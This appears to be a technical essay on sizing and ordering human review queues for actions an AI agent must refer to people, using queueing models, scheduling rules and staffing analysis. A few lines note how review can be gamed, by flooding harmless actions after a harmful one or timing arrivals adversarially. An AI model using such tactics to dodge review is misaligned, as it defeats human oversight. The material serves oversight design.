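*SARC* tests whether oversight is fast enough for actions that an agent must refer to a person before carrying them out. Its author, Gaston Besanson, considers the oversight structurally too slow if the mean wait in the M/M/c queue exceeds the reversal window. The suggested remedies include adding staff, changing the trigger for referring actions, and banning the action outright. The suggestion to refer actions earlier needs care because, by Besanson's account, a stricter trigger sends more cases to the queue and lengthens the wait.

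In one of Besanson's examples, an agent needs a manager's approval to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. If no decision arrives within 600 seconds, the system denies the order. Suppose ten managers handled 95 such orders an hour and took six minutes over each. The mean wait would be 594 seconds, six seconds under the limit, but 36% of orders would wait longer than 600 seconds if the managers dealt with all of them.

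When the mean wait equals the window, (cμ − λ)τ equals C, and the share that waits too long is C·e^(−C). That share is about 37% for a heavily loaded team, with C close to 1. Even a team with C = 0.1 would miss 9% of its deadlines.

The test can also be too strict. Denying an order on timeout works like dropping it, if denied orders leave the managers' queue. No order then waits beyond the window, so the plain M/M/c formula overstates the delay. With 95 orders an hour, only 2.7% would time out after the full ten minutes. With 98 an hour, the formula gives a mean wait of 28 minutes, which fails the test by a wide margin, but only 3.8% of orders would time out.

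These figures use ten minutes as the limit for starting a review, but in Besanson's example the decision must be made within those ten minutes. If managers need six minutes to decide, they have to start within four. At 95 orders an hour, 6.8% would then be denied for lack of time.

### A limit on the tail

A better test starts from the largest share of missed windows that the organisation will accept, written ε. If reviewers handle every action, the condition is

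C·e^(−(cμ−λ)τ) ≤ ε, or equivalently τ ≥ ln(C/ε) ÷ (cμ − λ).

For ε = 5% and 95 actions an hour, the usable window must be at least 34 minutes, more than three times the mean wait. With dropping, the 5% limit applies to the loss formula instead, and a window of about six minutes is enough.

*SARC* also requires an upper bound on the delay before a human decision. The exponential tail never reaches zero, so without a timeout some waits will exceed any chosen bound. Default denial sets a bound by ending the wait at the deadline.

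In after-the-fact review, a timeout leaves the action in place instead of blocking it. With a ten-minute window and 95 orders an hour, about 62 orders would time out every day. If 2% of orders were wrong, *SARC*'s rule would block about 61 good orders and one bad one. If the system placed orders first and let managers cancel them afterwards, all 62 would stand, including the bad one. An organisation that holds actions for review should therefore set ε based on how much harm blocking good ones does, while one that reviews them afterwards should consider how often unreviewed actions are wrong and how much damage they do.

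Timeouts in *SARC* are also more disruptive than ordinary refusals, because the agent plans again after a manager refuses an order, but a timeout ends its run.

### How load and window length change the missed share

For the ten reviewers, the two formulas give the following shares of actions that miss the usable window. The first figure in each pair applies if reviewers handle expired actions, and the second applies if the team drops them.

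| Arrivals per hour | Mean wait without dropping | 5-minute window | 15-minute window | 30-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 minutes | 7.7% / 1.6% | 0.28% / 0.06% | under 0.01% / under 0.01% |
| 90 | 4.0 minutes | 29% / 3.9% | 5.5% / 0.58% | 0.45% / 0.05% |
| 95 | 9.9 minutes | 54% / 5.6% | 24% / 1.5% | 6.8% / 0.36% |
| 98 | 28 minutes | 79% / 6.8% | 56% / 2.5% | 34% / 1.0% |

At 90 actions an hour, the mean wait is less than the five-minute window, but without dropping the team misses 29% of deadlines.

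Forecasting errors matter most near full capacity. If a manager expects 95 actions an hour and 98 arrive, the share that misses a 15-minute window rises from 24% to 56% without dropping, but by only one percentage point with it.

Extending the window helps a lightly loaded team much more than a busy one. If no actions are dropped, the missed share halves with every extra ln(2)/(cμ − λ) hours. This halving time is about two minutes at 80 actions an hour, eight minutes at 95 and 21 minutes at 98. A team close to capacity may gain more by shedding a few actions an hour than by negotiating a longer window.

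If the team can tolerate missing 5% of its 15-minute windows, it can accept just under 90 actions an hour without dropping and about 103 with dropping, which is slightly more than it can review. The Boots and Tijms expression doesn't apply at that load, but the general formulas in Zeltyn and Mandelbaum do. These formulas also correct the fluid approximation near a load of 1. At 100 actions an hour, the fluid model predicts that a team with dropping misses no windows, but the exact figure is 3.4%. At 105 an hour, the fluid model gives 4.8% and the exact formula 6.2%.

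## Which action to review next

An overloaded team can review at most a fraction 1/ρ of actions, whatever order it reviews them in. The order still determines which actions the team reaches, how long each one stands before review, and, at lower loads, how many the team misses. Deadlines are enough to find the best order when all actions matter equally, but if some could do far more harm than others, a team that looks only at deadlines can spend its time on the less harmful ones.

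### Earliest-deadline order

Earliest-deadline order means reviewing first the action whose usable window closes soonest. The proof that it maximises coverage rests on an exchange.

Any schedule can be rearranged into earliest-deadline order without reducing the number of reviews that start in time. Suppose a reviewer opens action B while action A, whose window closes sooner, is also waiting. If A was due to be reviewed later, the two can swap slots. A's original slot began before A's window closed, so it also begins before B's closes. If A was going to expire, the reviewer can open A instead of B, which keeps the count the same, and a reviewer may still be free to take B later. Repeating these changes produces earliest-deadline order.

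The swap works only if both reviews take equally long or nobody can tell beforehand which will take longer. *Maximizing Service Reward for Queues with Deadlines* (Raviv and Leshem, 2018) gives an example where the scheduler knows how long each job takes. One job must start within 10 seconds and takes 30 seconds, and another must start within 20 seconds and takes 5. In earliest-deadline order, the second job expires while the first is running, but in the opposite order both start in time.

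The published theorems differ in their assumptions. According to Kruk, Lehoczky and Shreve (2006), in *Accuracy of State Space Collapse for Earliest-Deadline-First Queues*, Panwar and Towsley's theorem covers any number of servers, but it requires memoryless service times and allows a server to interrupt a job for a more urgent one. Atar, Biswas and Kaspi (2014), in *Fluid limits of G/G/1+G queues*, list a companion result by Panwar, Towsley and Wolf for a single server who finishes each job before starting the next. That result allows any distribution of service times but requires Poisson arrivals. Decreusefond and Moyal add that Moyal generalised the result in 2005. Ten reviewers who each finish one review before starting another fit neither of the first two theorems exactly, although the exchange itself does not depend on the number of reviewers.

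Both theorems compare only schedules in which nobody sits idle while work is waiting. A reviewer could sometimes do better by staying idle, to be free for a very urgent action that arrives a minute later.

If every action has the same usable window, the oldest waiting action is always the next to expire, so earliest-deadline order is the same as first-come order. The team that handles 95 transfers an hour with a 15-minute window misses 1.5% of them with dropping, and reordering its first-come queue would not reduce that unless reviewers could tell which reviews will be quick.

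### Windows of different lengths

Suppose half of the 95 actions have a usable window of 5 minutes and the other half 25 minutes, so the mean is still 15. In first-come order with dropping, the team misses about 10% of the short windows and almost none of the long ones, or 5.1% overall. Earliest-deadline order puts a new short-window action ahead of any long-window action that has waited less than 20 minutes.

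No simple exact formula gives the loss under this order, but there is a good approximation for loads near 1. Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues (2011), in *Heavy Traffic Analysis for EDF Queues with Reneging*, estimate lost work, which is the service time that customers still needed when their deadlines passed, as a share of all the work that arrives:

lost work ≈ [(1 − ρ)/ρ] ÷ (e^(θD) − 1), where θ = 2(1 − ρ)/σ².

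D is the mean window. The variability measure σ² is the arrival rate times the sum of the variances of the service times and the gaps between arrivals.

The formula is for a single server, so the ten reviewers have to count as one who works ten times as fast. At 95 actions an hour, σ² is about 0.02 hours and θ is about 5 per hour. With D = 0.25 hours, the estimate is 2.1%. For a fixed 15-minute window, the exact figure for ten reviewers is 1.5%, so the approximation is somewhat too high.

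The formula uses only the mean window, so under earliest-deadline order a mixture of 5- and 25-minute windows should lose about as much as a uniform 15-minute window. That is less than half of what first-come order loses for the same mixture. Software that sorts the queue achieves this reduction without any extra reviewing.

Kruk and colleagues checked the approximation in simulations with a billion arrivals for each setting, at a load of 0.98. With memoryless service times, theory and simulation agreed almost perfectly. Dropping expired work cut the amount that missed its deadline by a factor of 40 to 50. In their model, unlike in a review queue, the server can interrupt a job and the deadline applies to the end of service. The share of customers lost is about equal to the share of work lost for memoryless service times, but it is about twice as large if every job takes equally long, since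 a customer who runs out of time has on average already received half the service.

### Earliest-deadline order in overload

In the fluid limit that Atar, Biswas and Kaspi derive, sorting by deadline during lasting overload makes the backlog grow until it is as large as it would be if the team reviewed nothing. This happens because reviewers always take an action that was about to expire anyway, so their work hardly shortens the queue.

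With the ten reviewers, 150 arrivals an hour and exponentially distributed windows averaging 24 hours, earliest-deadline order keeps about 3,600 actions waiting, and nearly every review starts just before the window closes. In first-come order, only 1,200 actions are waiting, and reviews start after a 9.7-hour wait, often with a good deal of time left. Coverage is 67% in both orders. When all windows are 24 hours long, reviews start at the last moment in either order.

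### Newest-first order

Newest-first order is the opposite of first-come order. Reviewers take the most recent action, and older ones move down the queue.

When an action arrives during overload and goes to the top of the queue, a reviewer opens it as soon as reviews completed since its arrival outnumber newer arrivals. With 150 arrivals and 100 completions an hour, each new event is an arrival with probability 0.6 and a completion with probability 0.4. By the standard gambler's-ruin calculation, the chance that completions ever outnumber newer arrivals is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The actions reviewed this way wait an average of 1/(150 − 100) of an hour, or 1.2 minutes, and all but about one in a thousand of them start within half an hour. The other third of actions wait until the overload ends or their windows close.

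With newest-first order, coverage is again 67%, but a typical reviewed action has waited a minute instead of a day. The benefit of the shorter wait depends on how the harm develops. Suppose a wrong action does harm at a steady rate for 48 hours unless someone reverses it. A reversal after 24 hours prevents half the harm, so with perfect reviewers, first-come order prevents about 33% of all harm and newest-first order prevents nearly 67%. If the harm is the same whenever the reversal comes, as with a payment that the bank recovers in full, the shorter wait by itself doesn't prevent any more harm.

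Early review also protects against misjudging the usable window. If the software assumes 24 hours when the real window is 23, nearly every review in first-come order starts an hour too late. Coverage then falls from 67% to almost zero, while coverage in newest-first order barely changes.

A team can get the same protection in first-come order by dropping actions early. The length of the window does not affect long-run coverage in overload. A team that drops everything older than 20 hours therefore still covers 67% and has four hours to spare on each review. Dropping actions after one hour would also work while the overload lasts.

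A one-hour cutoff and newest-first order both miss actions that first-come order would reach if the overload is temporary. Suppose 150 actions an hour arrive for 48 hours and then the rate falls to 80. The team reaches every action in time if it works in first-come order with the full 24-hour window. With a one-hour cutoff, it discards about 2,300. In newest-first order, 2,400 older actions are still waiting when the overload ends. The team works back through them at 20 an hour, from newest to oldest, and reaches only about 340 before their windows close.

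Newest-first order also has an odd advantage for teams that don't drop expired actions, because reviewers do not open old actions while newer ones are waiting. The following shares of actions miss their usable window:

| Arrivals and window | First-come, expired kept | First-come, expired dropped | Newest-first, expired kept | Newest-first, expired dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 an hour, 15 minutes | 24% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
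| 150 an hour, 24 hours, lasting | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For the ten reviewers, newest-first order reduces the share of late actions to 7.6% (first row), but those actions start 99 minutes past the window on average, compared with 12 in first-come order. Mean lateness over all actions, counting those that start in time as zero, rises from 2.8 minutes to 7.6. The lower share of late actions therefore does not conflict with Moyal (2007). *Convex comparison of service disciplines in real time queues* shows that if a single server keeps expired jobs and the load is below 1, earliest-deadline order minimises mean lateness and latest-deadline order maximises it. With equal windows, these are first-come and newest-first order.

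If nobody can reverse an action after the deadline, a review that is 99 minutes late is no worse than one that is 12 minutes late, but the longer delay may be worse if a late review still leads to compensation. Newest-first order is also easy to abuse, because anyone who can trigger many harmless actions right after a harmful one can delay the harmful one's review.

### When some actions could do more harm

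A deadline contains no information about what is at stake. Suppose one reviewer is free, each review takes six minutes, and three actions are waiting:

| Action | Usable window closes in | Expected harm if nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | €20 |
| B | 7 minutes | €50 |
| C | 8 minutes | €5,000 |

Expected harm is the chance that an action is wrong times the damage if it is. The reviewer can start one review now and another in six minutes, but a third could not start for twelve minutes, and every reversal window will have closed by then. In earliest-deadline order, the reviewer takes A and then B, which addresses €70 of expected harm, and C expires. Taking B and then C would have addressed €5,050 with the same coverage of two out of three actions.

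Raviv and Leshem explain why this loss is systematic. If a job's deadline is unrelated to its value, earliest-deadline order lets jobs expire regardless of value, so the jobs that get served are worth only the average. Their alternative keeps the queue in deadline order but checks, at each arrival, whether any job will now miss its deadline. If so, it looks at the jobs up to the first one that would be late and removes the one with the lowest value per minute of service. In the example, it removes A, and the reviewer takes B and then C.

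For a single server with equal service times, Raviv and Leshem prove that this policy serves as many jobs as earliest-deadline order and collects at least as much value. The policy is optimal when jobs have only two levels of value. The scheduler has to know each job's value, deadline and service time on arrival, which is realistic for the data packets they have in mind. A review team would have to estimate the value, and often the service time too.

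### The cμ rule and the cμ/θ rule

Two simpler rules sort actions into classes and give each class a fixed priority. The c in their names stands for the cost of an hour's delay. Below, h denotes that cost because c already denotes the number of reviewers, and μ is the number of reviews in a given class that one reviewer completes per hour.

The cμ rule gives priority to the class with the highest hμ, where h is the harm an action does per hour and μ is the number of reviews completed per hour. The rule follows from comparing two neighbours in the queue. Reviewing the first action before the second delays the second by 1/μ₁ hours, which does h₂/μ₁ of harm. The opposite order does h₁/μ₂ of harm, so the first action should go first if h₁μ₁ is larger than h₂μ₂. For example, an action that does €40 of harm an hour and takes 3 minutes to review has an hμ of 800, while one that does €60 an hour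 and takes 12 minutes has an hμ of 300, so the less harmful action goes first. Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2009), in *The cµ/θ rule for many-server queues with abandonment*, trace the rule to Smith and to Cox and Smith.

The comparison assumes that both actions wait until someone reviews them. If the harm can end without a review, as when a network block expires, how long it would last also matters.

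Write θ for the rate at which waiting actions of a class expire, so the mean time to expiry is 1/θ. Atar and colleagues show that in overload the priority should then follow hμ/θ. Their argument starts from a balance of flows. Let z be the number of reviewers working on a class and q the number of its actions waiting. In the long run, arrivals equal reviews plus expiries:

λ = μz + θq, and therefore q = λ/θ − (μ/θ)z.

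The waiting actions in a class do hq of harm an hour, which equals hλ/θ minus hμ/θ for each reviewer assigned to the class. The team can't change hλ/θ, so the best plan is to assign reviewers to the class with the highest hμ/θ until it needs no more, then to the next, and so on until the reviewers run out. Strict priority in that order approaches this plan as the team grows, whether or not reviewers can interrupt a review.

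Suppose 75 blocks of each of two kinds arrive every hour, and every review takes six minutes. A block of the first kind does €30 of expected harm an hour and lapses after 2 hours on average, while a block of the second kind does €10 an hour and lapses after 24. The cμ rule puts the first kind first, with a score of 300 against 100, but the cμ/θ rule puts the second kind first, with 2,400 against 600. The ten reviewers can handle all of one kind and a third of the other. If they review the first kind first, 50 blocks of the second kind lapse unreviewed every hour, after doing an average of €240 of harm each, or €12,000 in total. If they review the second kind first, 50 blocks of the first kind lapse unreviewed every hour, after doing an average of €60 each, or €3,000 in total.

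When most reversal deadlines pass, the harm becomes permanent, as when the window for reversing a money transfer closes. Atar and colleagues account for this with a penalty γ for every customer who leaves unserved, which changes the score from hμ/θ to hμ/θ + γμ. If only expiry does harm, the score is γμ, the harm that a review prevents times the number of reviews per hour. This score doesn't depend on the length of the window, so an overloaded team that reviews payments should rank classes by the harm prevented per minute of review, and not move a class forward merely because its deadlines are short.

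Both results about θ apply to large, overloaded teams and assume that windows and review times are exponentially distributed. Below capacity, the fluid model has no queue in the long run under any sensible review order, so it cannot be used to compare orders. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) studies large teams close to full capacity and derives a condition for two classes under which the cμ/θ rule prioritizes the wrong class.

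### Guarantees against the worst timing

The priority rules perform well on average when arrivals are random. Computer scientists have also studied what a scheduler can guarantee when arrivals come at the worst possible times, comparing the value it collects with what a scheduler that knew all future arrivals could have collected. Baruah, Koren and colleagues proved in *On the competitiveness of on-line real-time task scheduling* that no scheduler without this foresight can guarantee more than a quarter of the value collected by one with it, if a partly finished job is worth nothing.

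The difficulty arises, for example, when a single processor has almost finished one urgent job and a somewhat more valuable one arrives that must start immediately. Switching wastes the work already done, while finishing the current job means losing the new one. An adversary who can see which option the processor chooses can time the next job to make that choice a bad one.

Koren and Shasha later found an algorithm that achieves the guarantee of a quarter, which applies when all jobs are worth the same per minute of processing. If the most valuable jobs are worth k times as much per minute as the least valuable, the best possible guarantee is 1/(1 + √k)², which is less than 1% for k = 100. Shasha supervised Koren's 1993 doctoral thesis on the subject, *Competitive On-Line Scheduling for Overloaded Real-Time Systems*.

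These limits depend on very tight deadlines. Baruah and Haritsa's *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems* presents an algorithm that does better when every job has some slack. A review team with six-minute reviews and a 24-hour window has a lot of slack, and actions rarely arrive at the worst moments by chance, so the limit of a quarter is far too pessimistic as a forecast. It is more relevant when windows are a few minutes long and someone who wants a harmful action to go unreviewed can choose when the other actions arrive.

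### Ranking with an imperfect risk score

A team rarely knows which actions are dangerous, so it has to rely on a classifier's score. Suppose 200 actions an hour reach the ten reviewers, who can review 100 an hour. Of the 200, 20 are high-risk and 180 are ordinary. All reviews take the same amount of time.

If the team chooses at random, it reviews 50% of each group. If it could recognise every high-risk action, it would review all 20 and have 80 reviews left for the 180 ordinary ones, enough to cover 44% of them.

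Now suppose a classifier flags 80% of high-risk actions and, by mistake, 5% of ordinary ones, which comes to 16 high-risk and 9 ordinary actions an hour. The team reviews those 25 first and spreads its remaining 75 reviews at random over the 175 unflagged actions, so each of those has a 43% chance of being reviewed. On average, the team reaches 1.7 of the four high-risk actions the classifier missed, which brings its total to 17.7 of the 20 high-risk actions, or 89%.

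| How the team chooses | High-risk actions covered | Ordinary actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier first, the rest at random | 89% | 46% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 44% |

Ordinary actions lose little, because the high-risk group is small. Flagged actions wait much less, on average 1/(100 − 25) of an hour, or 48 seconds, even though the team as a whole is overloaded. Only about 0.2% wait more than five minutes. An overloaded team can therefore protect a small class of actions with short reversal windows, which it could not do by reviewing all actions in order of arrival.

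The spare capacity makes up for part of the classifier's errors. If the team could review only 20 actions an hour, it could still review every high-risk action if it knew exactly which ones they were. Using the classifier, it would have more flagged actions than it could handle, and its coverage of high-risk actions would fall to 64%.

Lowering the threshold for flagging helps only up to a point. Suppose the classifier could flag 95% of high-risk actions but would also flag 40% of ordinary ones. The 91 flagged actions would still fit into 100 reviews, and coverage of high-risk actions would rise to 95%. If the false-positive rate were 50%, the classifier would flag 109 actions. With random choice among them, coverage would fall to 87%, slightly worse than with the stricter threshold. A team that has the underlying scores can avoid this problem by reviewing the highest-scoring actions first.

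### Actions that nobody ever reviews

Under strict priority, the lowest classes get whatever review time is left, which may be none. Atar and colleagues describe their optimal policy as "effectively starving the lower service classes". This is the right outcome in their model because the team knows how much harm each class does. It is riskier when a classifier assigns the classes, because it puts some high-risk actions in the low class by mistake, and the team can't find out how many without reviewing that class.

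If arrivals rise to 800 an hour with the same mix, the original classifier flags 64 of the 80 high-risk actions and 36 of the 720 ordinary ones, which fills all 100 reviews. The other 700 actions, including 16 high-risk ones, get no review. If the classifier consistently misses one kind of harmful action, every action of that kind goes through unreviewed, and the team's records show no sign of it.

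One remedy is to reserve some reviews for a random sample of unflagged actions. If the team sets aside 5 of its 100 reviews an hour, it can review 95% of the flagged actions instead of all of them. The share of high-risk actions it reviews falls from 80% to 76%, so about three more an hour go unreviewed.

In return, the team examines 840 unflagged actions a week and would expect to find about 19 high-risk ones. It could then estimate that 2.3% of unflagged actions are high-risk, plus or minus about one percentage point. That range corresponds to 9 to 23 missed high-risk actions an hour and a sensitivity of 74% to 88%. After a month, the margin would be about half as wide, and the team would have examples for improving the classifier.

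The sample is reliable only if the software selects actions as they arrive and reviewers check them promptly. If reviewers instead pick at random from the backlog, actions with long reversal windows are overrepresented because they stay there longer. Prompt review also lets the organisation undo the errors that reviewers find, which it cannot do when they sample expired actions.

The number of reviews to reserve for sampling unflagged actions depends on how well the team knows its classifier's sensitivity. Right after a change to the automated system or the classifier, old estimates of sensitivity may no longer hold, so a larger sample is more useful. Once the estimate has been stable for some time, most of those reviews would prevent more harm if used on flagged actions.

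### When the harm becomes clearer with time

The rules so far score an action by what the team expects when the action arrives. In some queues, the possible harm changes while the action waits, and the team can watch it change. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, study this problem for social media posts, where the harm of a post that breaks the platform's rules grows with its views. Two of them work at Meta.

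They show with a small example that both the cμ rule and the cμ/θ rule can fail. In each period one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can check only one of them. A text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half the videos do no further harm and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart on arrival.

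A new video does more harm than a text, both at present (3 units against 2) and in expectation over its lifetime (15 against 10). Under both rules the reviewer therefore always takes the new video, and every text does its full 10 units of harm. If the reviewer instead waits one period and takes a video only if it is spreading, each video does 3 units of harm, and the reviewer has time for a new text in half the periods. The total harm then averages 3 + 5 = 8 units per period instead of 10.

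The new rule in Gocmen and colleagues corrects an action's score for the option to wait. The score is the action's harm in the current period plus its expected future harm. The rule caps the future part at the harm that one review could prevent elsewhere, because the team could still review the action later.

In the example, a review is worth 10 units because the reviewer could always spend it on another new text. A new video scores 3 for the current period. Its future adds 10 if it spreads and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 5, so its total is 8. A new text scores 2 + 8 = 10, so it goes first. One period later, a spreading video scores 6 + 10 = 16 and goes ahead of any text.

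As an overloaded system grows, the rule's average harm approaches that of the best possible policy in relative terms. In simulations with real view counts from YouTube videos and artificial probabilities of rule-breaking, a simplified version reduced harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with ranking methods that platforms use. A platform using it would need 11% to 20% fewer reviews for the same result. To achieve these savings in practice, a platform would have to predict future views about as well as the simulation assumes.

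Waiting is more dangerous with a reversal deadline than in the social media example, because the harm of a wrong action becomes permanent when the reversal window closes, whereas a post stops doing harm once it stops attracting views. A team could model this by adding the permanent harm to the last period before the deadline. Postponing a review would then make sense only if the team is likely to learn something useful well before that period and can still count on a reviewer being available when it does.

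## How many reviewers, and during which hours

Changing the order of review cannot make up for too few reviewers, or for deadlines that pass while nobody is at work. The staffing buffer is the number of reviewers beyond the offered load, c − R. At 95 actions an hour and six minutes a review, R is 9.5, so a team of ten has a buffer of half a reviewer. The right buffer size depends largely on how the usable window compares with the length of a disturbance. A random burst of arrivals lasts minutes, a weekend closure lasts 64 hours, and a bad forecast can last months.

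### Three staffing rules

A manager can staff a fixed share below R, a fixed share above it, or R plus a multiple β of its square root:

c = R + β√R.

Zeltyn and Mandelbaum worked out how each staffing rule performs as a call centre grows. With 10% fewer agents than R, nearly everyone waits and about 10% of callers give up, however large the centre is. With 10% more than R, the share of callers who wait shrinks exponentially with size, but agents are idle about 9% of the time. Under the square-root rule, the share who wait stays roughly constant, while the average wait and the share who give up fall in proportion to 1/√c, so a large centre can keep its agents almost fully busy and still answer quickly.

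They illustrate the three cases with half-hours from a single day at a US health insurer's call centre:

| Half-hour starting | Offered load | Agents | Callers who gave up | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | 180.4 | 163.4 | 9.4% | 67 seconds |
| 14:30 | 204.7 | 206.1 | 2.7% | 23 seconds |
| 17:00 | 112.1 | 135.0 | 0.0% | 2 seconds |

At 13:30, probably because of lunch breaks, the centre had 9.4% fewer agents than its offered load, and 9.4% of callers gave up.

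Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, explains the square root by imagining unlimited servers. The number of busy servers would then follow a Poisson distribution with mean R and standard deviation √R, so a buffer of β√R covers β standard deviations. With a limited team, more actions wait than this suggests, because a backlog takes time to clear. Halfin and Whitt proved in 1981 that without deadlines the share who wait approaches

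1 ÷ [1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For ten reviewers and 95 actions an hour, β is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.81, close to the exact 0.83. In Mathijsen's comparisons, staffing levels based on this limit differ from the exact ones by at most one server. The rule is much older than the proof. Erlang reported in 1924 that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used it since 1913.

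### Staffing with no buffer

Zeltyn and Mandelbaum describe a call centre that receives 6,000 calls an hour, each lasting four minutes. The offered load is 400, and the centre employs exactly 400 agents. If no callers hung up while waiting, the queue would grow without limit. If callers are willing to wait about four minutes on average, half of them get an answer at once, the average wait is five seconds, agents are busy 98% of the time, and 2% of callers hang up.

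The 2% is easy to derive if patience is exponential. Every caller then leaves at the same rate, whether by finishing the call or by hanging up, so the number in the system has the same Poisson distribution, with mean 400, as it would with unlimited agents. On average about eight callers are waiting, and 8/400 is 2%. When c equals R, the loss is about 1/√(2πR), so a small team loses a much larger share. Ten reviewers receiving a total of 100 actions an hour, with exponential windows averaging six minutes, would miss 12.5%.

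Reversal windows of fixed length give better results, because no action expires early. In large, well-balanced call centres, waits are so short that losses depend only on the callers who hang up almost immediately. Mandelbaum and Momčilović (2012) prove this for general patterns of arrivals, service times and patience in *Queues with Many Servers and Impatient Customers*. If every caller to the 400-agent centre were willing to wait exactly four minutes, the centre would lose 0.23% of them instead of 2%.

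That figure comes from the fixed-window loss formula, which has a simple limit as the load approaches 1. It uses the Erlang B probability, written B, which is the share of arrivals lost when nobody can wait at all and anyone who finds every server busy leaves. With dropping and a load of exactly 1,

loss = 1 ÷ (1/B + cμτ).

The formula follows from adding up the probabilities of all the states an arriving action can find. Write x for the loss.

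1. If τ is zero, the loss is B and some reviewer is free with probability 1 − B, which is (1/B − 1) times the loss. A longer window leaves this ratio unchanged, because the window has no effect while a reviewer is free.
2. At a load of 1, the backlog has no tendency to grow or shrink. Every offered wait between 0 and τ is equally likely, and together these waits have probability cμτ·x.
3. Offered waits longer than τ have probability x, since those are the actions that expire.
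4. The total is x(1/B − 1) + cμτ·x + x = 1, which gives the formula.

Zeltyn and Mandelbaum give an easy recursion for 1/B. It starts at 1 and, for k = 1, 2, …, c, multiplies the previous value by k/R and adds 1. For c = R = 10 the result is 4.66, so B is 21%. A 15-minute window adds cμτ = 25 to 1/B, which is the number of reviews the team can complete in that time, so the loss is 1/29.66, or 3.4%. A 24-hour window adds 2,400, and the loss is 0.04%.

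### What a long window absorbs

Over 24 hours, random variation in arrivals and reviews changes the backlog by about 69 actions (one standard deviation), or 40 minutes of work for ten reviewers. The backlog can grow to 2,400 actions before anything expires, and random variation rarely makes it that large.

The following table shows how many reviewers a team needs to miss at most 1% of 100 actions an hour, with dropping:

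| Usable window | Reviewers | Buffer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (review at once or never) | 18 | 8 | 0.7% |
| 5 minutes | 13 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 24 hours | 10 | 0 | 0.04% |

Running without a buffer lengthens the wait for review. At a load of exactly 1, the average wait is about half the window, as Zeltyn and Mandelbaum show for fixed patience, so reviewers would reach a typical action after about 12 hours. If arrivals fell from 100 to 99 an hour, the average wait would fall to about one hour. A small buffer is therefore useful to a team whose wrong actions do more damage the longer they stand, even if the team would miss almost no deadlines without one.

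A 24-hour window also makes a single absence harmless. If one of ten reviewers is away for a day while 95 actions arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 120, which is little more than an hour's work for the team. With a 15-minute window, the same absence raises the share of actions missed from 1.5% to 6.8% until the reviewer returns.

A team must have enough reviewers to cover average absence, however long the window is. If each reviewer is away 10% of the time, a team that needs ten at work must employ at least 11.1. With long windows, the buffer therefore mainly protects against shortages that persist, such as regular absence, forecasts that stay wrong, and hours when nobody works.

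### When nobody is at work

Software can act all week, but many reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. With a usable window of 24 hours, any action taken between 17:00 on Friday and 9:00 on Sunday expires before reviewers return at 9:00 on Monday. That period covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24% of actions if they arrive evenly.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on coverage for any schedule:

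coverage ≤ (open hours + the sum of min(τ, g) over all closures) ÷ 168,

where g is the length of a closure in hours. This schedule has 40 open hours, four closures of 16 hours and one of 64. For τ = 24 the limit is (40 + 64 + 24)/168, or 76%. With a 15-minute window, it would be only 25%, because nearly everything done at night would expire too.

Suppose 20 actions an hour arrive around the clock, or 3,360 a week. Ten reviewers working weekday hours can complete 4,000 reviews a week, so their weekly load is 0.84, yet they miss the reversal deadline for 800 actions every weekend. Seven reviewers would be enough to review all the others in time, and adding more during the same hours would not reduce the 800.

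| Schedule | Usable window | Reviewer-hours a week | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 reviewers on weekdays | 24 hours | 280 | 76% |
| 10 reviewers on weekdays | 24 hours | 400 | 76% |
| 20 reviewers on weekdays | 24 hours | 800 | 76% |
| 10 reviewers on weekdays | 48 hours | 400 | 90% |
| 10 reviewers on weekdays | 64 hours | 400 | 100% |
| 8 on weekdays, 10 on both weekend mornings | 24 hours | 400 | 100% |

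These figures ignore randomness, which matters little with windows this long.

The weekend shifts in the last row run from 9:00 to 13:00. On Saturday the team reviews everything that has arrived since Friday evening. On Sunday it leaves 80 recent actions unreviewed, but it can still review them in time on Monday. The total number of paid hours stays the same, although weekend hours may cost more. A single eight-hour shift on Saturday would not be enough, because actions taken between 17:00 on Saturday and 9:00 on Sunday would still expire.

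If the organisation can set the window, the simplest remedy is to lengthen it, for example by keeping deleted files for longer. Each extra hour between 24 and 64 saves 20 actions a week. If Monday is a public holiday, the window has to be 88 hours. With a longer window, mistakes made on Friday evening stand all weekend, and ten reviewers do not clear the backlog until late on Wednesday. If a bank or regulator sets the window, the organisation has to change the shifts or reduce what the software does at the weekend.

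Zeltyn and Mandelbaum studied a large US bank's call centre that was open around the clock. At peak hours, it had 900 to 1,200 agents on weekdays and 200 to 500 at weekends.

### Arrival rates that change during the day

Now suppose 150 actions an hour arrive during a 12-hour day and 40 an hour at night, an average of 95. With a 15-minute window, the team has to match staffing to arrivals, with 16 reviewers by day and 5 at night to miss the deadline on no more than 1% of actions. With a 24-hour window, 10 reviewers on duty around the clock are enough. The backlog grows by 600 actions during the day, which makes the longest wait six hours, and the team clears the backlog overnight.

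For long windows, a manager can check any rota by comparing two running totals. At every moment t, the number of reviews completed must be at least the number of actions that had arrived by t − τ. If it is lower, some actions have expired.

When windows are short and reviews are long, staffing also has to account for a lag. The number of busy reviewers trails the arrival rate by roughly the length of a review, because reviewers are still working on earlier arrivals. Mathijsen simulated this with arrivals from a real emergency department and a mean service time of two hours. Staffing based on the current arrival rate made the share of patients who waited swing widely over the day, while staffing based on the lagged load kept it near the target. The lag is too short to matter when reviews take six minutes.

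### One large team or several small ones

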